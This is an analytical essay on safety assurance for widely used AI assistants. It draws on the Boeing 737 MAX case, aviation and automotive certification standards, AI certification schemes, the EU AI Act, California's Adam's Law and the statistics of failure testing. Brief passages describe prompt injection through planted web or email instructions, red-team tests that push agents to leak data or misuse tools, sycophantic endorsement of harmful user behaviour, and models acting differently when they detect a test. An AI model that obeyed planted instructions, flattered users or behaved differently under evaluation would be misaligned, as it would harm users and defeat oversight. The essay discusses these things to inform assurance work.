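# Assuring the safety of widely used conversational AI: certification, operator training, layered safeguards and incident monitoring

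## What assurance means and why mass use makes it hard

Safety assurance is the work of giving people good reason to believe that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and product safety have each developed methods for this over decades. AI assistants are products, such as ChatGPT, that run on a language model and that people use by conversation. More than a billion people now talk to one each week, but there are no settled methods for assuring their safety. The older fields' methods are the natural place to look, but engineers developed them for very different machines.

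Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system is safe enough for its use. Others need to be able to check the evidence because they can't judge a system's safety from its maker's confidence alone. "Safe enough" means that some risk remains and somebody has to decide how much to accept. Assurance for one use may not hold for another. A sedative that is safe enough on a hospital ward, with a nurse nearby, may not be safe enough at home.

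Safety depends on what the system will actually do, whether or not anyone can show this in advance, so a product can be safe without assurance or dangerous despite many approvals. Testing supplies part of the evidence for assurance, but a test result covers only the cases that the testers ran, and somebody still has to justify extending it to the cases that users will bring. Legal compliance means that a product meets the rules in force, but those rules may rest on a false assumption, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

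### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to the US House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). Both crashes involved a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. When a sensor registered a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

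Four long-standing practices should have kept a faulty sensor on the 737 MAX from causing a crash, but each relied on another that was failing. Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product, organisation or person meets a stated standard. Training and licensing prepare the operator, the person who runs or supervises a system in use. Layered safeguards are protective measures arranged so that a later one can catch what an earlier one misses. Incident monitoring collects reports of accidents and near misses so that people can correct the system before another occurs.

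The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017 as the newest member of a family first certified in 1967. This route lets a manufacturer reuse some earlier analyses and tests. Since 2009 the FAA had also let Boeing appoint people to make some certification findings on the FAA's behalf. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's national transport safety committee, traces how MCAS went through this process. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds to an unintended activation in normal flight, and so rated it "major", the second-lowest of four grades of severity. Boeing therefore did not have to do the more rigorous failure analysis that the two higher grades require. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the rating and did not update the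 stabiliser's safety assessment. The FAA's own flight-control specialists may therefore not have known of the change. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* quotes a finding by the government's auditors that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash.

The same rating decided how many sensors MCAS needed. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. KNKT explained that for a "hazardous" failure the aircraft should depend on sensors with less than a one-in-ten-million chance of failing, which generally means comparing two, while one in a hundred thousand is enough for a "major" failure. KNKT put the rate on the 737 MAX at about one in a million, which is acceptable for a "major" failure but ten times too high for a "hazardous" one. That estimate is based on a single failure in a fleet that had not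 been flying long.

Official bodies disagree about whether the single-sensor design complied with the rules. KNKT concluded that it "met all certification requirements", while the House Transportation Committee (2020) held that it contradicted an FAA requirement and long-established engineering principles. Either the rules allowed a dangerous design or the regulator failed to apply them. In both cases, the aircraft's certificate gave passengers unjustified confidence. A second sensor would not have fully solved the problem, because two sensors can fail together for a shared reason, such as the same bad repair. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

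The three-second assumption made the pilots a safeguard. Yet in March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight-crew manual and the list of differences from earlier models, arguing that it worked automatically in the background, and the FAA accepted this. Pilot training did not mention it either. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other effects of a faulty sensor, such as contradictory speed and altitude readings and a control column that shakes to warn of a stall. KNKT also noticed that, under the method used, safety analysts counted on the crew to remedy failures but left human error out of their probabilities.

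A near miss exposed all of this one day before the first crash. On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Denpasar fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that was out of alignment by 21 degrees, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down twelve times in the three minutes and 40 seconds the crew took to switch off the electric stabiliser control. They then flew on to Jakarta. Their log entry left out both the shaking control column and the switches they had used. The alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work, so the mechanics in Jakarta lacked that clue too. The airline's safety office did not process the crew's report until office hours the next day, although KNKT considered the event a serious incident that called for an investigation. Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning and did not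 use the switches before it crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

After the first crash, Boeing issued a bulletin that stressed the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has pointed out that every 737 MAX operator had received information about MCAS four months before the second crash. But a single sensor could still activate MCAS, and one did on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the second crash, on 10 March 2019. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2022).

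The official report on the second crash, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), took far longer, coming out more than three and a half years after the accident. The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the probable cause, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, while the NTSB wanted more detail about the sensor, which it thinks a bird had struck.

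Boeing and the FAA had to repair every practice at once. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. It also revised the manuals and the training. The FAA and Boeing then had to go back through certification, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

### What an AI assistant is

An AI assistant is built around a model, which is a very large mathematical function. The company that trains the model, called the developer, first runs an automatic process that adjusts the model's billions of internal settings until it predicts well how a piece of text continues. Further training steers it towards useful answers and away from certain requests. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down rule by rule, so there is no document in which an engineer could look up what a language model will do, as they could look up the conditions under which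 MCAS would act.

Users rarely interact with the model alone. The product around it typically includes standing instructions that the user does not see, classifiers that scan requests and answers and block some of them, a retrieval system that fetches documents, and a memory of earlier conversations. The model and each of these other separable parts are called components of the assistant. The deployer is the organisation that puts the assistant into use. It may be the developer, or it may be a bank or clinic that rents the model and adds its own instructions and documents. In the second case, the developer's tests may provide little information about the combination that a customer or patient uses.

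Users can type, say or upload anything, in almost any language. The software usually picks each next word partly at random from those the model calculates are likely, so the same question can get a sound answer once and a faulty one later. Developers also revise models, instructions and filters every few weeks, often without changing the product's name.

Assistants can increasingly use tools as well, to search the web, run programs, send email, alter files and make purchases. A mistake can then delete a folder or make a payment instead of only producing a bad sentence. Tools also give strangers another way to manipulate the assistant, by planting instructions in web pages or emails that it processes.

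Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), counted about 700 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, who sent some 18 billion messages a week. By comparison, the whole 737 MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the first crash. With mass use, even very rare failures happen often. Mass use also brings in people and situations that no test team thought of, and a bad update can reach much of the public before anyone notices the fault.

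### Four kinds of harm

The most familiar harm is wrong advice, such as a mistaken dose, a missed legal deadline, or reassurance about a symptom that needed a doctor. The harm depends on the user acting on the answer, which people tend to do. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should reject it, and a fluent, confident reply gives a layperson few cues that it is wrong.

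A conversational AI can harm vulnerable users without saying anything false. Replies that would not harm most adults may harm a child, a person in a suicidal crisis or someone with delusions. The damage may build up over weeks of conversation in which no one message looks alarming, so a reviewer who checks answers one at a time will tend to miss it.

In deliberate misuse, the user gets what he asked for and someone else is harmed, for example through fraud or malicious software. The user is best placed to report the problem, but he intended it. In an unauthorised action, the assistant uses its tools to do something that neither the user nor the deployer approved, either through its own error or because of planted instructions.

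An incident in any of these categories is an event in which an AI assistant caused harm or, in a near miss, easily could have. The four categories call for different safeguards. For example, better factual accuracy would reduce wrong advice but might make misuse easier.

### What differs from an aircraft or a reactor

- An AI assistant has no fixed purpose. An airliner carries people between airports, and its certificate covers stated operating conditions, the range of users, inputs and settings for which somebody has shown a system to be safe. The same assistant may handle homework, chest pain and a tax return within the hour, and "safe enough for its use" then has no single use to refer to.

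- It has no trained operator. The person in charge of the conversation may be twelve years old, or ill, and is often also the person at risk. Boeing's assumptions about pilots proved wrong even though every pilot held a licence. A developer can assume much less.

- Nobody can specify its behaviour completely. In classical risk analysis, engineers list every adverse event *i*, estimate its yearly frequency *f* and its consequence *c*, and add up the products: R = Σ *f*ᵢ*c*ᵢ. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that this works where analysts can name the bad outcomes and mainly need their probabilities, and that it is impractical for systems built on language models, where the list has no end. They recommend qualitative strategies from other fields of engineering instead, such as fail-safe design and several dissimilar filters. The difference from aviation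 is one of degree, since Boeing had a far shorter list to make and still left out repeated activations by a faulty sensor.

- Some users try to defeat the safeguards. A sensor fails at a rate that engineers can estimate from its history. An attacker looks for the one phrasing that works, tells others about it, and changes tactics when the developer blocks it, so yesterday's failure rate is a poor guide to tomorrow's. Airports keep saboteurs away from the controls, whereas a public assistant has to take input from anyone who signs up.

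- It changes every few weeks. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017, and one mid-programme change to MCAS still slipped past people who should have examined it.

Assurance is easier for assistants than for aircraft in one respect, because a developer can correct or withdraw an assistant for all its users within hours, which no aircraft manufacturer can do with a fleet.

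Researchers disagree about whether comparisons across such a gap are worth making. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, develops fast and unpredictably, and is hard to detect. Hatz replies that it is useful even to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right as a matter of method, but much of the literature she covers concerns weapons and rivalry between states, and it offers less guidance on running a reactor or an assistant safely.

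Supporters of certification want an assessor, an outside person or body that tests, audits or certifies, to approve AI assistants or their components before release. Sceptics reply that no feasible amount of testing could justify certification, or that assessors depend too heavily on the companies they assess. Advocates of training would focus on teaching the people who build, deploy and use the assistants. Those who favour layered safeguards expect each one to fail sometimes and rely on the next to catch what it misses, while their critics expect a single weakness to defeat every layer. Some would accept imperfect products and concentrate on catching incidents early and correcting them fast. Others would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Some of them doubt that anyone could write one for an assistant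 meant to do everything.

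## The case for certifying systems and components before release

Supporters of certification start from the problem that customers can't judge safety for themselves. Someone buying a kettle can't tell whether the insulation inside it will hold, and someone asking an AI assistant about a rash can't tell how often it gets such questions wrong. Experience with the product doesn't help much, because dangerous failures are rare and a wrong answer often looks like a right one. Makers therefore can't charge extra for being careful, and they save money by being careless. An assessor with the right skills and access can inspect the product for customers before anyone gets hurt.

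Developers of AI assistants may have a stronger incentive to cut corners than kettle makers, because some faults in assistants attract users. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a legislative analysis, cites Stanford computer scientists who found that AI-generated answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than people did. Users of the flattering systems came to trust them more and to want to use them again. A developer that removes the flattery may therefore lose users to one that keeps it, unless both must pass the same check.

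The case for certification is also commercial. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects independent checks to make firms more willing to adopt AI (*Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, 2025). It counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, which together contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but specialists in independent assessment were a fairly small part of that market.

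Supporters can also cite older industries. In the United States, fire insurers began paying for tests of electrical goods in the 1890s. The laboratory that grew out of those tests, UL, still revisits factories to check that new units match the sample it tested. Fatal accidents per airline flight have fallen by more than 90% since the 1960s. In 1976, Congress required approval before sale for the riskiest medical devices, after a contraceptive device that had needed no approval injured thousands of women.

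It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from certification, because aircraft also got better engines, better-trained crews and better incident reporting over the same decades. The clearest benefit may be the power a certificate gives a regulator. Certification failed to catch the fault in the 737 MAX, but the FAA could still ground the aircraft until Boeing corrected it.

### How aviation certifies software

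Aviation regulators accept a standard called DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. They certify the aircraft or engine with the software in it, not the software alone. The standard dates from 2011, and its predecessor, DO-178B, from 1992.

Engineers first work out the worst that could happen if the software malfunctioned. This sets its assurance level: A if the result could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if safety would not be affected. The developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D, and none at level E. Boeing rated MCAS "major", which corresponds to level C. Underestimating the severity of a failure therefore lowers the requirements for all the work that follows.

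The developer then has to link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, a system requirement might be that an aircraft gives a warning when cabin pressure drops too far. A high-level software requirement might be that the warning sounds within one second of a low reading, and a low-level one might specify how the program compares the sensor's value with a stored limit. A programmer writes the code for that comparison, and testers run it with values just above and just below the limit, and with no value at all.

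An inspector should be able to follow this chain in both directions, from each requirement to its code and tests to find anything the developer forgot to build or test, and from the code back to the requirements to find anything nobody asked for. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, points out that such unrequested code counts against the applicant even if it works correctly. Testers also measure which parts of the program their tests have run. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which catches conditions that have no effect or the wrong effect.

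Someone then has to judge whether the evidence supports the developer's claim. A test report may not support it if, for example, the testers used a different version. Under DO-178C, the evidence has to demonstrate the particular property, agree with the other records, and pass review by someone other than the person who produced it. The requirement for independence is stricter at higher levels, and at level A it applies to 30 of the 71 objectives.

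Changes can undo all this. Aviation engineers rely on software tools, such as programs that check test results automatically, and an error in a tool could hide a fault in the aircraft's software. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool, which means showing that engineers can trust its output. Zietsman distinguishes three cases in which an applicant wants to use a qualified tool again:

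- Nothing has changed, including the tool's version, its records, its surroundings and the job it has to do. The old qualification still holds.

- The tool is the same but runs in a new environment. The applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's operating requirements still apply, and has to requalify the tool if it can't.

- The tool itself has changed. The applicant must requalify it, after an analysis of which earlier evidence remains valid.

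The test is whether a change affects how the tool's output supports the certification, however small the change looks. The applicant has the burden of proof. If regulators applied the same rule to AI assistants, a developer that replaced a model or edited its standing instructions would lose the certificate until it had shown that the old evidence still applied.

Inspectors can't apply DO-178C directly to a trained model because it has no programmer-written code to trace back to a requirement. Zietsman accepts this and proposes applying the same discipline to documents that people write, such as an assistant's standing instructions. These would have to state what counts as success, how to check it, what is out of scope and when the document expires. In his study, 37% of such documents fell below a quality threshold, but the figure needs independent confirmation because he is promoting the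 framework behind the research. The proposal would require few resources and make an assessor's work easier, but it would not show that the model follows its instructions.

### Certifying a component for a system its maker does not know

A company that makes computer chips for cars may not know whether a chip will control the brakes or the windows. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, deals with this through the "safety element out of context", a component that its maker develops based on assumptions about the vehicle it will be used in.

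The maker first writes down what it assumes the component will do in the vehicle, how serious a failure would be, and which safety requirements the component will therefore have to meet. It designs and tests the component against those assumed requirements, and an assessor may certify the result. The maker then sells the component with a safety manual that lists the assumptions, for instance that the supply voltage stays within a certain range, or that another device will shut the system down within a few milliseconds of an error signal.

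The certificate supports the claim that the component meets its safety requirement if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, so the carmaker has to compare each assumption with the real vehicle. Where one doesn't hold, the carmaker can change the vehicle, have the component changed, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

Certifying components is attractive for AI because thousands of deployers build on a small number of models and filters. One thorough assessment of a component could serve them all, including clinics and schools that could never afford their own. The certificate for a classifier that detects signs of suicidal intent, for example, would have to list the languages and age groups tested, the longest conversation the classifier can process, and the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The certificate would also rest on the assumptions that every message passes through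 the classifier and that an alarm leads to a useful response. A deployer that shows the classifier only the latest message to save money has broken an assumption and can no longer rely on the certificate.

The method fails if an important assumption is missing from the list or never reaches the people who need it, as with Boeing's assumption about pilots. The list is much harder to write for a whole language model than for a chip or a classifier, because the model's behaviour depends on the instructions, documents and tools that each deployer adds. Components that work well separately can also work badly when combined, so the deployer would still have to test the finished assistant.

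### What assessors can certify in AI today

Several certificates for AI already exist, but they cover very different things. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which is both the UK's standards body and a large certification company, offers more than one of them, so a customer who sees its name on a product could easily mistake one certificate for another.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. BSI (2026) presents it as a repeating cycle of planning, carrying out the plan, checking the results and correcting what went wrong. To obtain the certificate, an organisation must assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, audit itself and act on what it finds. A certified organisation has satisfied an auditor that these processes exist and work, but it has not shown that any particular assistant is safe. Of two certified developers, one could sell a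 much more dangerous product than the other because it had decided, through an orderly process, to accept more risk.

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three further schemes that BSI announced on 14 October 2026. One of them applies the idea of orderly management to a single product. According to BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment*, it can cover a product, system, model or module, so the maker of a component could use it too. The assessors use guidance on AI risk from the US standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. A company that shows it identifies and controls the product's risks systematically receives a certificate, a technical report and the right to display BSI's Mark of Trust. Members of the public who see the mark are unlikely to realise that it does not indicate how often the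 product gives harmful answers.

BSI also tests finished language-model applications, such as chatbots and summarising tools, with the customer's own instructions, documents and filters in place. The tests can check whether answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of abusive language. The customer receives an independent evaluation of the application's strengths and weaknesses.

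BSI's tests give direct evidence about behaviour, but only on the questions that BSI asked and for the version that it tested. None of the measures that Biometric Update lists covers harm that builds up over weeks of conversation, or users who try to defeat the filters. Tests of this kind can't prove that a model can be trusted, though BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* advertises the service with the words "Prove that the LLM you have adapted can be trusted."

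An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task with little supervision. AIUC-1 is a private certification scheme for agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification procedure. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited as an auditor, so he has an interest in the scheme's success.

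The customer first chooses which agent to certify. AIUC looks for gaps in the customer's policies and technical safeguards and helps close them. It then runs tests that try to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or obey planted instructions. Finally, an auditor compares the evidence with the standard, which contains more than 50 requirements on privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and wider harm to society. Most customers finish within four to eight weeks. According to Schellman, the tests cover thousands of scenarios and AIUC repeats them every quarter, which suits products that change every few weeks better than an annual check would.

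The certificate holder has shown that a particular agent coped with those attacks and that the company has controls around it. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define an agent, so the seller decides what to submit, with which tools and data, and the buyer may be using a different combination. Zeltser also notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and on harm to society, and that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results.

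Zeltser worries most that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that leniency would cost them money, because their insurance business would cover losses on certified agents. BSI may also be involved in an AIUC-1 certification, but according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, it audits only the customer's policies, processes and operational controls.

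The EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk purposes, including selecting job applicants, grading students and judging creditworthiness. AI that serves as a safety component in an already regulated product, such as a medical device, can also count as high-risk.

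For most purposes in Annex III, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. No outside body makes a formal statement, so this isn't certification as defined here. The main exception is biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance or inferring emotions, where the maker may need a notified body, which is an assessor authorised by a government. AI in regulated products generally follows the assessment route that already applies to the product. If the maker later makes a substantial change to a high-risk system that it hadn't planned for in the original assessment, it has to repeat the procedure. DO-330 is similar, although it requires the applicant to prove that a change is harmless.

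An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties. Biometric Update reports that they will apply to the purposes in Annex III from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Some supporting standards have arrived in the meantime. IT Brief New Zealand reports that companies following one of them, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, will benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means regulators will assume that these companies meet the corresponding duties unless evidence shows otherwise.

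The third of BSI's October schemes prepares companies for the biometric assessment. BSI reviews their technical documentation, their quality management and, where relevant, the model and its data. The scheme is a pilot because BSI is not yet a notified body. Until it becomes one, a good result shows that a company is ready for the legal assessment but can't replace it. DEKRA, a German testing company, has accreditation for the same kinds of system but has not announced that it is a notified body either.

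A completed EU assessment means that the maker or, for some systems, an outside assessor has judged that the system meets the AI Act's requirements for its stated purpose. It doesn't cover other purposes. An assistant sold for ranking job applicants will need an assessment, but a general assistant that millions of people ask about their health, debts and marriages usually won't, as long as its maker doesn't offer it for a high-risk purpose.

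### California's Adam's Law

California has gone further for children. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, applies to companion chatbots. An earlier Californian law defines these broadly, as AI systems that hold human-like conversations, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. The definition excludes customer-service bots, among others, but probably covers many general assistants. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, attributes his death to coaching by ChatGPT. In it, one of the law's authors argues that technology companies have long put profit ahead of children's safety.

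The statute uses "operator" for the company that offers a chatbot; "company" is the word used here. From 1 July 2027, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that admits children must carry out and document a risk assessment before it offers a new or substantially modified chatbot. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. The assessment has to summarise the results of any tests for four kinds of harm to children:

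- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe psychological or emotional harm
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination.

The company must also describe its methods and, if it used only public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), justify that choice. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found. It doesn't have to submit the assessment to a regulator or wait for approval, so this step is not certification either. The law also doesn't set a failure rate above which the company can't release the chatbot.

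Other protections apply whatever the assessment finds. By default, the chatbot must not carry over memories of earlier conversations or send push notifications, and a child can use it for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, though the rule on memory is looser for children of 16 and over. The company must have a procedure for suicidal crises and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or flattering excessively. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone.

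A chatbot already on the market needs its first outside audit by 1 January 2029, and one released after that date needs an audit before release. Further audits follow every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor examines whether the company has set up and followed the policies the law requires, and reports on how the company tested its safeguards. The Attorney General and the public receive summaries, and the Attorney General can demand the full report for cause.

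These provisions are weaker than those in the June draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed. That draft called for annual audits, with the full reports sent to the Attorney General, and for researchers to have access to anonymised data. Industry groups had objected that the duties were too prescriptive and would burden start-ups.

A modified chatbot needs an extra audit before release if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, but the company writes that assessment. A company that underestimates the effect of an update, as Boeing did when it gave MCAS more control over the stabiliser, can release it without outside review. Families can sue over harm caused by missing default protections or a missing crisis procedure, but not over a poor risk assessment. Only public prosecutors can enforce the risk assessment duty, with penalties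 of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

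## Whether testing can support a certificate for an AI assistant

Adam's Law sets no maximum failure rate for a chatbot, and BSI's Mark of Trust doesn't guarantee one. A certificate that stated a maximum would be more useful to customers, because they could judge whether the risk suited their purpose. The assessor would then need evidence that the assistant's failure rate stays below that maximum. Testing is the obvious source of evidence, and how much testing is needed depends on how rare the failures have to be.

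### How many tests a low failure rate requires

Suppose an assistant does harm in a fraction *p* of its conversations, and an assessor tests it on *n* conversations drawn at random from those that users will have. The chance that none of them does harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. An assessor who sees no harm in *n* conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

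To show a failure rate below 1 in 10 million, the assessor needs about 30 million conversations without a failure, or about 47 million if one fails. Assuming a billion people each hold twelve conversations a week, an assistant that just meets this standard will still fail 1,200 times a week.

Someone also has to judge the answers. A person who spent one minute on each of 30 million conversations would need 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work. Another model could do the grading, but if it misses half of the harmful answers, a clean run shows only that the failure rate is below 6/*n*.

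In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli did similar arithmetic for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

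Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program, whose failure rate had fallen fairly regularly with each repair, to the rate that a flight system would need. They estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less.

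Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a failure-free record should give an observer who has no other reason to trust the system. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the probability that the system will run for a further time *t* without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. By the same reasoning, 30 million test conversations without a failure give even odds of a failure in the next 30 million. At 12 billion conversations a week, users would have 30 million conversations in about 25 minutes.

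Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the developer's record, but a good record adds less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if all *n* products of a method have been sufficiently safe, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will be too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in a row, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will not be sufficiently safe.

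Assistants are easier to test in parallel than aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of the equipment, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Many deployers can also accept a higher failure rate than would be acceptable in an aircraft. A town council might tolerate one wrong answer in 10,000 from an assistant that explains parking permits. Showing this takes about 30,000 conversations without a wrong answer, which reviewers could check in 500 hours. Testing is therefore much more likely to support a claim of a moderate failure rate for a narrow assistant than a very low one for a general assistant.

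### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to turn statistics of this kind into a legal certificate. They object that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require safety without stating an acceptable failure rate. In their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations, ε, that the system must handle. They compare setting δ to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility.

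An assessor then checks the system with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA:

1. The assessor takes an input that the system handles correctly and generates many slightly altered versions of it, for example with added noise.

2. For each version, RoMA records how much confidence the system gave to the strongest wrong answer.

3. RoMA checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. It then calculates from the curve how likely an alteration is to push a wrong answer over a set threshold.

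4. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ.

The third step makes the procedure attractive because it estimates the rate of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. Hydrologists similarly estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from thirty years of river levels. The certificate would also have a clear meaning, and other assessors could repeat the test without access to the model's internals. After a material update, the assessor would rerun the procedure with the same δ and ε.

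The estimate depends, however, on how well the curve fits the scores, and Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often don't follow it when testers introduce typing errors. In those cases the formal guarantee fails. In one comparison RoMA still came within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure. That error is small for many purposes, but it is 17,000 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10 million.

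The margin in the fourth step is also a problem because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule about averages that Levy and Perl concede is very conservative. Keeping the margin to 1 in 10 million with 95% confidence would take about 150 trillion sampled inputs, compared with 30 million for counting failures.

The tools also suit conversation poorly. They measure whether a correct answer survives small changes to the input, so a question that the model always gets wrong drops out of the sample. They need a fixed set of possible answers, so that the strongest wrong answer can be identified. Free conversation has no such set, unlike a classifier that either raises an alarm or doesn't. Levy and Perl's own example is an emergency-braking system, offered as a proof of concept rather than a trial on a real product. Their first stage looks more useful for assistants than their second,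 since an authority could publish a maximum failure rate and let assessors count failures in the ordinary way.

### What makes a test representative

All these calculations assume that the test conversations resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert results from one environment to another. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which even minor changes in wording or format switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%.

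A sample can represent users as a whole and still provide little evidence about the people most at risk. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves someone in a suicidal crisis. A random sample of 30 million conversations would contain about 3,000 of these. If they all went well, the assessor could only conclude that the assistant fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such conversations. The certificate's figure of 1 in 10 million would be true on average but badly misleading for people in crisis. Assessors can test high-risk groups more heavily, but they must first identify them.

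Even in aviation, engineers find it hard to list a complex system's operating conditions in advance. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives them from records. A new situation counts as inside the operating conditions if it is close enough to the recorded ones. This suits quantities such as speed and altitude, but closeness is harder to define for conversations, where replacing "me" with "my son" in a question about medicine can change the correct dose. A developer can sample records from an earlier version of its assistant, but people may use the new version differently, especially if it can do more.

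If harm builds up over six weeks of conversation, each trial must last six weeks with one user, and the assessor needs *n* such trials. Volunteers can't complete a trial any faster, and the developer may well replace the version they are using before it ends. Simulated users can get through the conversations more quickly, but then somebody has to show that they behave like lonely teenagers or people with delusions.

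The 3/*n* rule doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because it assumes that conversations are drawn at random, and attackers choose their wording. A phrasing that would turn up by chance once in a trillion conversations can defeat the safeguards every time an attacker uses it. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from their certificate partly for this reason. Assessors can hire people to attack the assistant and report how long they took to succeed, which is useful evidence but doesn't give a failure rate.

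A model may also respond differently when its input looks like a test. Test questions are often tidier than real ones, and the people or files in them may be obviously invented. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warning that evaluators are losing the ability to study models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. If he is right, more tests of the same kind would help the assessor measure the failure rate under test conditions more precisely, but not the rate in use.

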